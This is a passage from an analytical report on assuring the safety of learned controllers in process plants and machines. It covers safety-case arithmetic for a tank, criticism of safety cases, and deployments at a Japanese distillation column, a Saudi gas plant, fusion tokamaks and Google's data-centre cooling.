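| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The controller missed two of the three requirements in trials that started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues send it back to stage 3 for new plans. The developers' own tests had not examined these starts separately, which supports having a separate verification team. The example ends there, and the paper only describes what the teams would do next, in stage 6. One option is to add a shield to the trained policy.

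### Do the results support the claims?

The 60.2% success rate does not show that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. With 1,000 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 63%. A controller with a true success rate of 59% would do at least this well in almost one test out of four. To show 60% with 95% confidence, the developers would have needed 626 successes instead of 602. If the true rate is 60.2%, showing that it exceeds 60% with the same confidence would take about 160,000 trials, so it would make more sense to train a better controller.

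Repeating the cycle increases the chance of approving a bad controller. Suppose the developers retrain five times, each new controller has a true success rate of 59%, and the pass mark is 600 successes in 1,000 trials. Each controller has about a 27% chance of passing, so there is an almost 80% chance that at least one passes. The hidden tests also lose some of their value after the first failure. Once the developers know that the vehicle performs poorly near the obstacle, they will sensibly train it there, and the verification team then needs difficult situations that the developers haven't seen.

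The second requirement limits every run, but the test result is an average. If three runs in four spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fourth spent 49, the average would be 16, about the same as in the internal tests, although a quarter of the runs would have broken the 20-step limit. A reviewer needs to know what share of runs exceeded the limit, which the same trials could have shown.

The collision requirement has better support. The internal tests gave a collision rate of 7.56% over 1,000 trials, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the whole range is below the 10% limit. (That would be 75.6 collisions, so either the percentage or the number of trials must be slightly wrong.) Near the obstacle, however, the rate was 7.6% over 250 trials, with a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the range extends above the limit.

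By the same reasoning, the 57.6% success rate near the obstacle doesn't prove that the true rate there is below 60%. Sending the controller back was still right, because developers have to show that it meets the requirement. The average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones also means that some runs broke the 20-step limit.

The printed formulas for the model checker contain a mistake. They define state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but then require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in most missions and seldom reach the goal. The printed reward has a similar problem because it subtracts a collision penalty of −10, which adds 10 points. The results look sensible, so the software probably used the right versions. A real safety case would need a confidence argument to show that it did, because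 a model checker does not check whether a formula states the intended requirement.

### A safety case for the tank

The vehicle's only protection is its network, whereas a process plant has other layers of protection. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends building the safety case for the whole system. For the tank, suppose a learned controller moves the slower valve, a shield filters its actions, and a separate shutdown function closes the feed when the level reaches 3.8 m. The liquid is flammable, and the company tolerates one overflow in 100,000 years.

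Operators may have only twenty seconds to respond to the tank's alarm, so a cautious safety case gives them no credit. The remaining layers could meet the target like this:

10 dangerous proposals a year × 1/1,000 missed by the filter × 1/1,000 shutdown failures = 1 overflow in 100,000 years

| Rests on | Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Proposes at most 10 dangerous actions a year | 110 days of supervised trial operation without one | Retraining, a different liquid, a new upstream schedule |
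| Filter | Misses at most 1 dangerous action in 1,000 | Proof that the shield's table is correct; 2,995 rig tests without a miss | Inflow above 0.03 m³/s, a worn valve, a wrong level reading |
| Shutdown system | Fails at most once in 1,000 demands | Failure records for its parts; regular tests | A bypassed switch, a leaking feed valve, skipped tests |
| All three | Fail independently | Separate sensors, valves and power supplies | A shared gauge |

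Comparing the claims shows that the shield described earlier conflicts with the shutdown system, which trips at 3.8 m. The shield keeps the level below 4 m and allows up to 3.975 m when the valve is passing 0.02 m³/s, so the network could trip the shutdown system in ordinary operation. The engineers have to recalculate the shield for 3.8 m, which lowers its limit with the valve shut from 3.625 to 3.425 m.

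The network and filter together must not let the tank reach the shutdown level more than once in 100 years. This is a stronger claim than HSE allows for an ordinary control system, so the company would have to develop and assess the filter as a safety function.

The last row of the table is easy to overlook. Suppose the network and the filter share a gauge that sticks once in 20 years while the tank is filling. Neither reacts, so only the shutdown system can prevent an overflow. The stuck gauge alone then causes an overflow once in 20,000 years, five times as often as the company tolerates. A second gauge for the filter would fix this if the two gauges seldom fail together.

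The engineers could also make no claim about the network and argue that the filter keeps the tank safe even if the network proposes a dangerous action at every step. The filter would then have to block over three million dangerous actions a year and could miss only one in about 315 million. No realistic test could demonstrate this, so the safety case would depend on the proof, the hardware's failure rate and the assumptions about inflow, valve and gauge. But the engineers could retrain the network without changing the overflow argument.

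### After retraining

Any change to the plant or the software can invalidate part of a safety case, and it isn't always obvious which part. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* explains that many safety cases leave assumptions unstated, so the analysis of a change becomes informal and subjective. Because the tank's claims are written out, engineers can trace how retraining the network affects each one. The claim about the network needs new evidence. The filter's rig tests also need reviewing if the testers chose the dangerous actions from the old network's mistakes. The shutdown system's claim still holds.

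A cautious first step in collecting new evidence is to run the new network alongside the old one, without access to the valve, and count how often the filter would have blocked it. But the old network still controls the tank's level, so this test cannot show whether the new network would gradually move the tank toward unsafe levels on its own. The test can rule out a bad network, but approval should wait for a supervised trial in which the new network moves the valve.

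New hardware can change how a network behaves even if nobody retrains it. Paterson and colleagues describe a network that has to run on a small device which stores its weights less precisely. They repeat the verification tests on that device and apply AMLAS's deployment stage to every later update. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may change an AI model without telling the system's owner, which breaks the assumption that the approved version stays the same. A plant can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the network and blocking remote updates.

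Monitoring should test the claims on which the safety case depends. If the network proposes ten dangerous actions a year, as claimed, four in the same month should happen only about one month in a hundred, which would be a good reason to investigate. An inflow above 0.03 m³/s needs an immediate response because the filter's proof no longer applies. Even one shutdown caused by the controller should prompt a review, since the rate predicted in the case is one in a century. The log of each event should include the minutes beforehand, because the action that caused the problem may have come many steps earlier.

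Paterson and colleagues distinguish this kind of monitoring from periodic checks on whether the requirements are still right. Their example is an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Its use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system detected a cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue, so counting wrong diagnoses would not have revealed the problem.

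### The case against safety cases

In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan, although its safety case had concluded that it was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, says that the safety case missed obvious risks and that the system had created a culture of "paper safety". The other failings he lists include excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators and the assumption from the outset that the aircraft was safe. His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

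Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, became the best-known critic of safety cases with *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She summarised her objections in *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list prompted by a newspaper article. Her main concern is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and reviewers are prone to the same bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

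Defenders mostly accept the danger and try to build opposition into the process. Hawkins has developers look for challenges to each step of the argument and deal with them before continuing. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a documented search for "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail, and describes a counter-case that argues for the opposite conclusion. Someone assigned to argue that the tank will overflow would probably find the shared gauge quickly.

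*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects faulty arguments about small drones. One is that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well, but 100 flights without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 3% per flight. Another relies on an upgraded flight control system without explaining how it differs from the old one. A company could easily make the same mistake with a retrained network.

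Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge arguments of every possible kind. In offshore oil, she writes, Norway had about 100 highly qualified specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had around 60 inspectors for 3,500. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that a regulator who challenges each case is an essential part of the system, and that Britain and Australia already have such regulators. He worked on Britain's offshore regime, so he is hardly neutral. He and Leveson largely agree that safety cases need experts to challenge them, but they disagree about whether governments will pay for this.

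Nobody knows whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support this. He cites a 2003 review that found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, partly because some had never examined their operations so systematically. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at York, where much of the method originated, but in *Safety Cases* they call the evidence for its value poor. They add that the same is true of most safety activities, because major accidents are rare and no company will build the same plant twice for a comparison.

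Leveson prefers detailed rules based on experience, and points out that civil aviation has an excellent record with them. Learned controllers have not yet been in operation long enough to derive such rules, and process plants differ from one another far more than aircraft of the same type do. A safety case is probably the best option for now, but her point about expertise applies even more strongly here, since a reviewer has to understand the process, the safety system and the training method. Even five authors who all work on safety assurance missed the swapped states in the vehicle example.

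## What have learned controllers done in real plants and machines?

Learned controllers run equipment in a chemical plant in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Others have shaped the plasma in fusion experiments and operated cooling systems. Most of the figures from industry come from companies that sell or use the controllers. The protections around these controllers are more conventional than the shields, barrier functions and proofs in the research literature.

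### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

One of the longest industrial records comes from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now by ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from Yokogawa, which supplies the plant's control system, explains why this is difficult. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, or the quality of the butadiene suffers. The column runs on waste heat and expensive steam, and changes in the weather upset the balance.

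The staff had tried to automate the two most important valves with ordinary control loops and with advanced process control, the industry's name for model-based methods such as MPC. Neither worked, so operators set the valves by hand. In an interview in *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan recalls that they had to make an adjustment every 10 to 15 minutes.

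From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a learned controller set both valves. At the old rate, the operators would have made 3,400 to 5,000 adjustments in that time. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the operators essentially only had to monitor the column, and that all the butadiene was good enough to ship.

Yokogawa and JSR introduced the controller in stages over 18 months. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it. They then compared its behaviour with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and with live data, while veteran operators judged its instructions. Next, operators typed its valve settings into the control system. Finally, the controller moved the valves itself.

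The hand-entry stage is a better test than running a new controller alongside the old one, because the plant responds to the new controller's choices. But an operator can decline to enter a setting that looks wrong, so this stage tests the controller and the operator together.

During the trial, the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block actions under unsafe conditions. Its control system worked alongside separate emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. The companies planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. A plant staff member told Yokogawa that they could simply stop the AI and go back to normal operation.

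For these two valves, however, returning to normal operation meant that an operator would have to resume adjusting them every few minutes, whereas a Simplex design would switch to a verified automatic backup. The plant ran on manual adjustment for years, so the fallback is known to work. It will work less well as operators lose practice, which is a good reason to have them take over occasionally.

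Operators also need to recognise when to intervene. During the 35 days, they phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Those moves turned out well, but an operator watching a screen cannot easily tell a good but unfamiliar move from a mistake. The staff now feel comfortable leaving the controller alone, so they stop it unnecessarily less often, but they could also be slower to stop it when they need to.

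### What the 40% measures

The column's operators kept using the controller after the trial. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption in March 2023. The company reported that the controller had run stably for almost a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and had used 40% less steam than manual control. According to Gopalakrishnan, the customer calculated and approved the figure for carbon dioxide emissions, which also fell by 40%.

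According to a footnote in the announcement, the reduction is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's total. If a quarter of the steam served that purpose, the column's total consumption would fall by 10%. Yokogawa gives no tonnages or production rates and does not say whether it adjusted for differences in weather. A fairer test would alternate weekly between manual and learned control within one season.

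Manual control is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, since a human operator cannot adjust two valves at the same time. It was the right baseline for this plant, where the staff had already tried the alternatives, but the result does not show that a learned controller beats a good MPC system. When Yokogawa (2023) launched a version for small industrial controllers, it reported that the learned controller settled an experimental furnace in about 10 minutes, compared with about 30 for a PID controller that had tuned itself. A PID controller tuned by an expert might have done better.

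The two accounts of Yokkaichi differ on what happened after a maintenance shutdown in early 2022. The 2023 announcement calls the controller robust because the same model "could remain in use" after modifications to the plant. According to the customer story, Yokogawa revised the controller using data from the plant, and the new, more stable version went into use in April 2022. Both can be true if the old version would still have worked. In that case, however, the new version was in use for most of the year of operation, and the evidence that the old one was robust is much weaker than the announcement suggests.

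The distinction matters for a safety case because a retrained controller starts a new operating record. If the first version ran for 840 hours without a dangerous failure, that record supports, with 95% confidence, a dangerous failure rate below about one in 12 days. A full year without one would support a rate below about one in four months. To support HSE's limit for ordinary control systems, one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the same version would have to run for 34 years without one. These figures don't show that the column is unsafe, because separate safety equipment provides most of its protection. A member of the plant's staff put the controller's reliability at "100%", but an operating record this short can't establish that.

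The controller keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level, and the staff would like to reduce this to 2%. For the tank, whose target is 2.5 m, a 5% band would run from about 2.38 to 2.63 m. A safety engineer would also want to know the largest deviation from the target, how long it lasted and what caused it.

### A kernel method

Yokogawa developed its algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning that uses kernels in place of a deep neural network, so it is almost certainly not deep reinforcement learning. Gopalakrishnan traces the algorithm to an earlier kernel algorithm that the institute's researchers used to train robots with many moving joints.

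A kernel measures how similar two situations are. A typical kernel method estimates the value of an action by comparing the present situation x with examples from training:

value ≈ w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + w₃k(x, x₃) + …

Each k is a similarity, usually between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w. Suppose the tank's examples all lie between 2 and 3 m, and the kernel is a bell curve with a width of 0.25 m. At 3.9 m, even the nearest example has a similarity of only 0.0015. Unless the weights are very large, the estimates for all the valve settings will be close to zero, so the choice between them is almost arbitrary. A deep network would extrapolate, which could be better or worse. With the kernel method, low similarities at least serve as a simple warning, and a designer can set the controller to hand over control whenever all of them are low.

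*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related algorithm, FFDPP, which uses a faster approximation of the kernel. Both algorithms are based on dynamic policy programming, which keeps learning stable even with little data. "Factorial" means that the algorithm splits the possible actions into parts. For ten valves with ten positions each, it can work with 100 individual settings instead of 10 billion combinations.

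In a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, FFDPP learned a stable policy without knowing the plant's equations. It increased output and performed about as well as a leading model-based controller. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) also classifies FFDPP as model-free. Before the Yokkaichi trial, Yokogawa tested FKDPP on a training rig of three connected water tanks, where it had to control the level in the lowest tank while a device randomly disturbed the flow.

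FKDPP's main attraction is that it needs little training. Purdum cites 30 learning trials, although that number means little without the length of each trial. Gopalakrishnan says the method doesn't depend too heavily on the simulator's accuracy. Projects still take one to two years, mostly because of testing and validation.

He explains that the algorithm enforces the safety limits by penalizing the controller during training. Like any penalty in the reward, this discourages a dangerous action without blocking it, so his comparison of the limits to boundaries that the controller cannot cross deserves some caution.

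The Yokkaichi controller uses kernels rather than a deep network, so it is weaker evidence for deep reinforcement learning than it first appears. It shows that a controller can learn in a simulator and then run real valves for years, but it provides little evidence about the particular weaknesses of deep networks, such as their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. An assessor still faces many of the same problems with a kernel policy, because its learned weights do not contain a readable safety limit either.

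### Several controllers at a gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses several FKDPP controllers at once to run a unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. In such units, a liquid containing amines absorbs the acid gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive them out so it can be reused. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so this process is more obviously hazardous than keeping a column level steady.

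Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports that Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator, checked their reliability and introduced them in three phases. The plant's existing safety functions remain in place. In their first results, announced in October 2025, the companies reported 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and much less manual intervention.

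A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. The report does not name the valves or pumps that the controllers move, the baseline for the savings or who measured them. It also gives no figure for the acid gas left in the treated product, which matters because circulating less amine saves energy but can leave more hydrogen sulphide in the gas. Savings of 10 to 15% would be impressive if the gas stayed just as clean, but much less so if the unit ran closer to its permitted limit.

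When several controllers learn to work together, switching one off changes the plant that the others have to control. Four controllers can be on or off in 16 combinations, and a test with all four running covers only one of them. The safest simple rule would be to switch them all off together, provided the operators can then handle the whole unit. A more ambitious alternative would be to test every combination in the simulator.

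### From special project to standard function

Yokogawa has now moved the method into its main product, CENTUM, a distributed control system. Such a system is the network of controllers and operator screens that runs a plant's ordinary loops. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version with standard AI functions, on sale from 19 November 2026. According to the title, this version "supports" AI control but "carries" AI estimation, so customers may still need to obtain a trained control model separately, as they did with the 2023 version for small controllers.

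Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French article, published without human review, describes an "AI control block" that runs in the same controller as the ordinary loops. The block uses a model trained with FKDPP to calculate commands, and operators monitor it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The estimation function runs on a separate station and uses temperatures, pressures and flows to calculate quantities that are hard to measure directly, such as a concentration.

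In the earlier design that Gopalakrishnan described, a small program outside the control system sent commands over a data link. Moving the policy into the controller removes that link, which could fail or give an attacker a way in. But the learned policy and the conventional loops then share hardware, so one fault could stop both. A backup PID loop should preferably run on a different controller. The shutdown system has to be separate in either case.

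Wider use would also produce more evidence, although less than the number of plants suggests. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. If 300 plants used the AI block for a year, they would run it for a combined 2.6 million hours, more than the 300,000 needed to support a rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. But each plant would have its own policy, so the combined hours would be good evidence about the shared software but weak evidence about any single policy.

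Each policy may also take less effort to develop. Yokkaichi had veteran operators, weekly meetings with the supplier and a government subsidy for industrial safety projects. The 2023 service was meant to let people with no AI expertise build and install a model. This makes the method practical for smaller plants, which are probably also the least able to check whether their simulator is accurate.

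### Plasma in a magnetic field

Fusion experiments offer clearer examples of deep reinforcement learning. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

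The network trained entirely in a simulator, where crossing an operating limit ended the run with a large penalty. On the real machine, a conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the network at a planned moment. The network then produced a range of plasma shapes. In one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, making 2,000 decisions on a system that would quickly become unstable without control.

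The researchers published their method and measurements in a scientific journal, and the experiment is good evidence that a deep network trained in a simulator can control real equipment. It is weaker evidence that such a controller would be safe over long periods. TCV runs in short pulses with specialists present, and people stay out of the machine while it operates. A power station would have to run for months, and losing control of its much larger plasma could badly damage the vessel.

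PACMAN, from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is a framework for running several learned models together. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes its four stages. The first collects the tokamak's measurements and checks them for errors. In the second, learned models predict how the plasma will behave next, and in the third, controllers use those predictions to calculate commands. The final output stage resolves conflicts between controllers, enforces strict hardware limits and sends the commands to the machine. The loop takes about 20 milliseconds.

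The researchers tested PACMAN in five experiments on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In one, a model trained by reinforcement learning took complete control of the heating systems. In another, a learned model predicted an instability called a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds in advance, and the system adjusted the plasma to avoid it. That is enough time for ten passes through the control loop, whereas conventional controllers can detect a tearing mode only after it has started. The other three experiments covered bursts of energy at the plasma's edge, waves driven by fast particles, and the plasma's density and rotation. Only the heating experiment is described as reinforcement learning, so the other four should not be counted as successes for learned policies.

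The output stage protects the equipment from commands that exceed the equipment's limits. But a command within those limits can still make trouble unavoidable later, as with the tank's slower valve. To prevent this, the output stage would also need a model of how the plasma responds.

PACMAN's designers value rapid change. The first model took months to install and the second took a couple of days, and one of the lead researchers describes retraining a model and installing a new one a week later. This pace suits a research machine, but in a chemical plant each new model would need a review of the safety case, and a week would hardly be enough for the supervised trial.

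### Cooling and combustion

Mistakes are easier to correct in cooling, because temperatures change slowly and a conventional controller can usually take over. In 2016, DeepMind and Google reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used to cool a data centre by up to 40%. Operators carried out the recommendations at first, but in 2018 the companies announced that the system was directly controlling cooling in several data centres.

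Every five minutes, Google's controller took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of many possible combinations of actions, and chose one that would save energy within the safety limits. Energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the networks received more data, according to Google's own calculations. The system resembles model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model as much as it resembles a trained policy, because it searched for its actions during operation.

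The safeguards were more elaborate than those Yokogawa describes:

- The system estimated its confidence in each prediction and discarded actions with low confidence.
- It checked each chosen action against the operators' safety limits, and the data centre's own control system checked it again.
- Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the system then transferred smoothly to conventional rules.
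- Continuous monitoring triggered the same transfer automatically if the AI broke its limits.

As a precaution, Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than necessary and accepted smaller savings as a result.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a related system at two facilities outside Google, saving about 9% of the energy at one and 13% at the other. Their paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes evaluation, learning from recorded data and respecting constraints as major difficulties. The savings are well below the data-centre figures, but the sites and baselines differ too much for a direct comparison.

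The developers of DeepThermal, the combustion system described earlier, reported deploying it in four large coal-fired power plants in China and improving combustion efficiency. The system learned from recorded operation and a learned simulator, which avoids random experiments on a burning furnace. A boiler has its own protection system against dangerous pressure or loss of flame, so here too the learned component optimises operation while conventional equipment provides protection.

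### Protections in use and in research

All these systems have some protection outside the learned policy, but few of these protections include the calculations behind the research methods' guarantees.

| Protection in use | Example | Closest research method | What that method would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties during training | FKDPP, TCV | Constrained learning | A stated limit on expected cost |
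| Limits on each command | PACMAN, Google | Shield or predictive filter | A check that the plant can still be kept safe afterwards |
| Return to ordinary control | Yokkaichi, Google | Simplex | A calculated last safe moment to switch |
| Rejection of uncertain actions | Google | Detection of unfamiliar conditions | Measured rates of missed faults and false alarms |
| Separate shutdown equipment | Yokkaichi | None; this is standard practice | – |

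Yokogawa's accounts of Yokkaichi describe interlocks, staged tests and procedures, but no formal guarantee for the learned policy. Degrave and colleagues relied on simulation and experiment to validate their policy. Zhong and colleagues flew a quadrotor with a formal bound on its risk, but only in a laboratory test.

One practical reason for the gap is that companies often choose reinforcement learning because they lack a usable model, and most guarantees require one. Speed can be another obstacle. The barrier filter that Yun and colleagues tested took 0.62 milliseconds per decision. That would fit easily into PACMAN's 20-millisecond loop or the 10-millisecond cycle of Yokogawa's small controllers, but it is too slow for TCV's controller, which has only 0.1 milliseconds.

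Neither reason rules out a shield for a slow process like the Yokkaichi column. A shield for the liquid level needs only bounds on how fast the level can change, not a full model of butadiene purity or energy use. Those bounds are harder to find for the column than for the tank because the liquid boils, but the staff can check them against years of plant records. If the shield kept the level within its limits whatever the policy did, the staff could also retrain the policy with much less risk. They are working on a new version and plan to go back to the current one if the new one fails.

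Published reports contain the least information about failures. Yokogawa reports that it observed no problems in the year-long test, but its accounts omit how often operators stopped the AI, how often an interlock acted and how close the level came to a limit. Companies could publish those figures without revealing trade secrets. They have little reason to announce a controller they tried and abandoned, so a list of successful deployments cannot show what share of attempts succeed.
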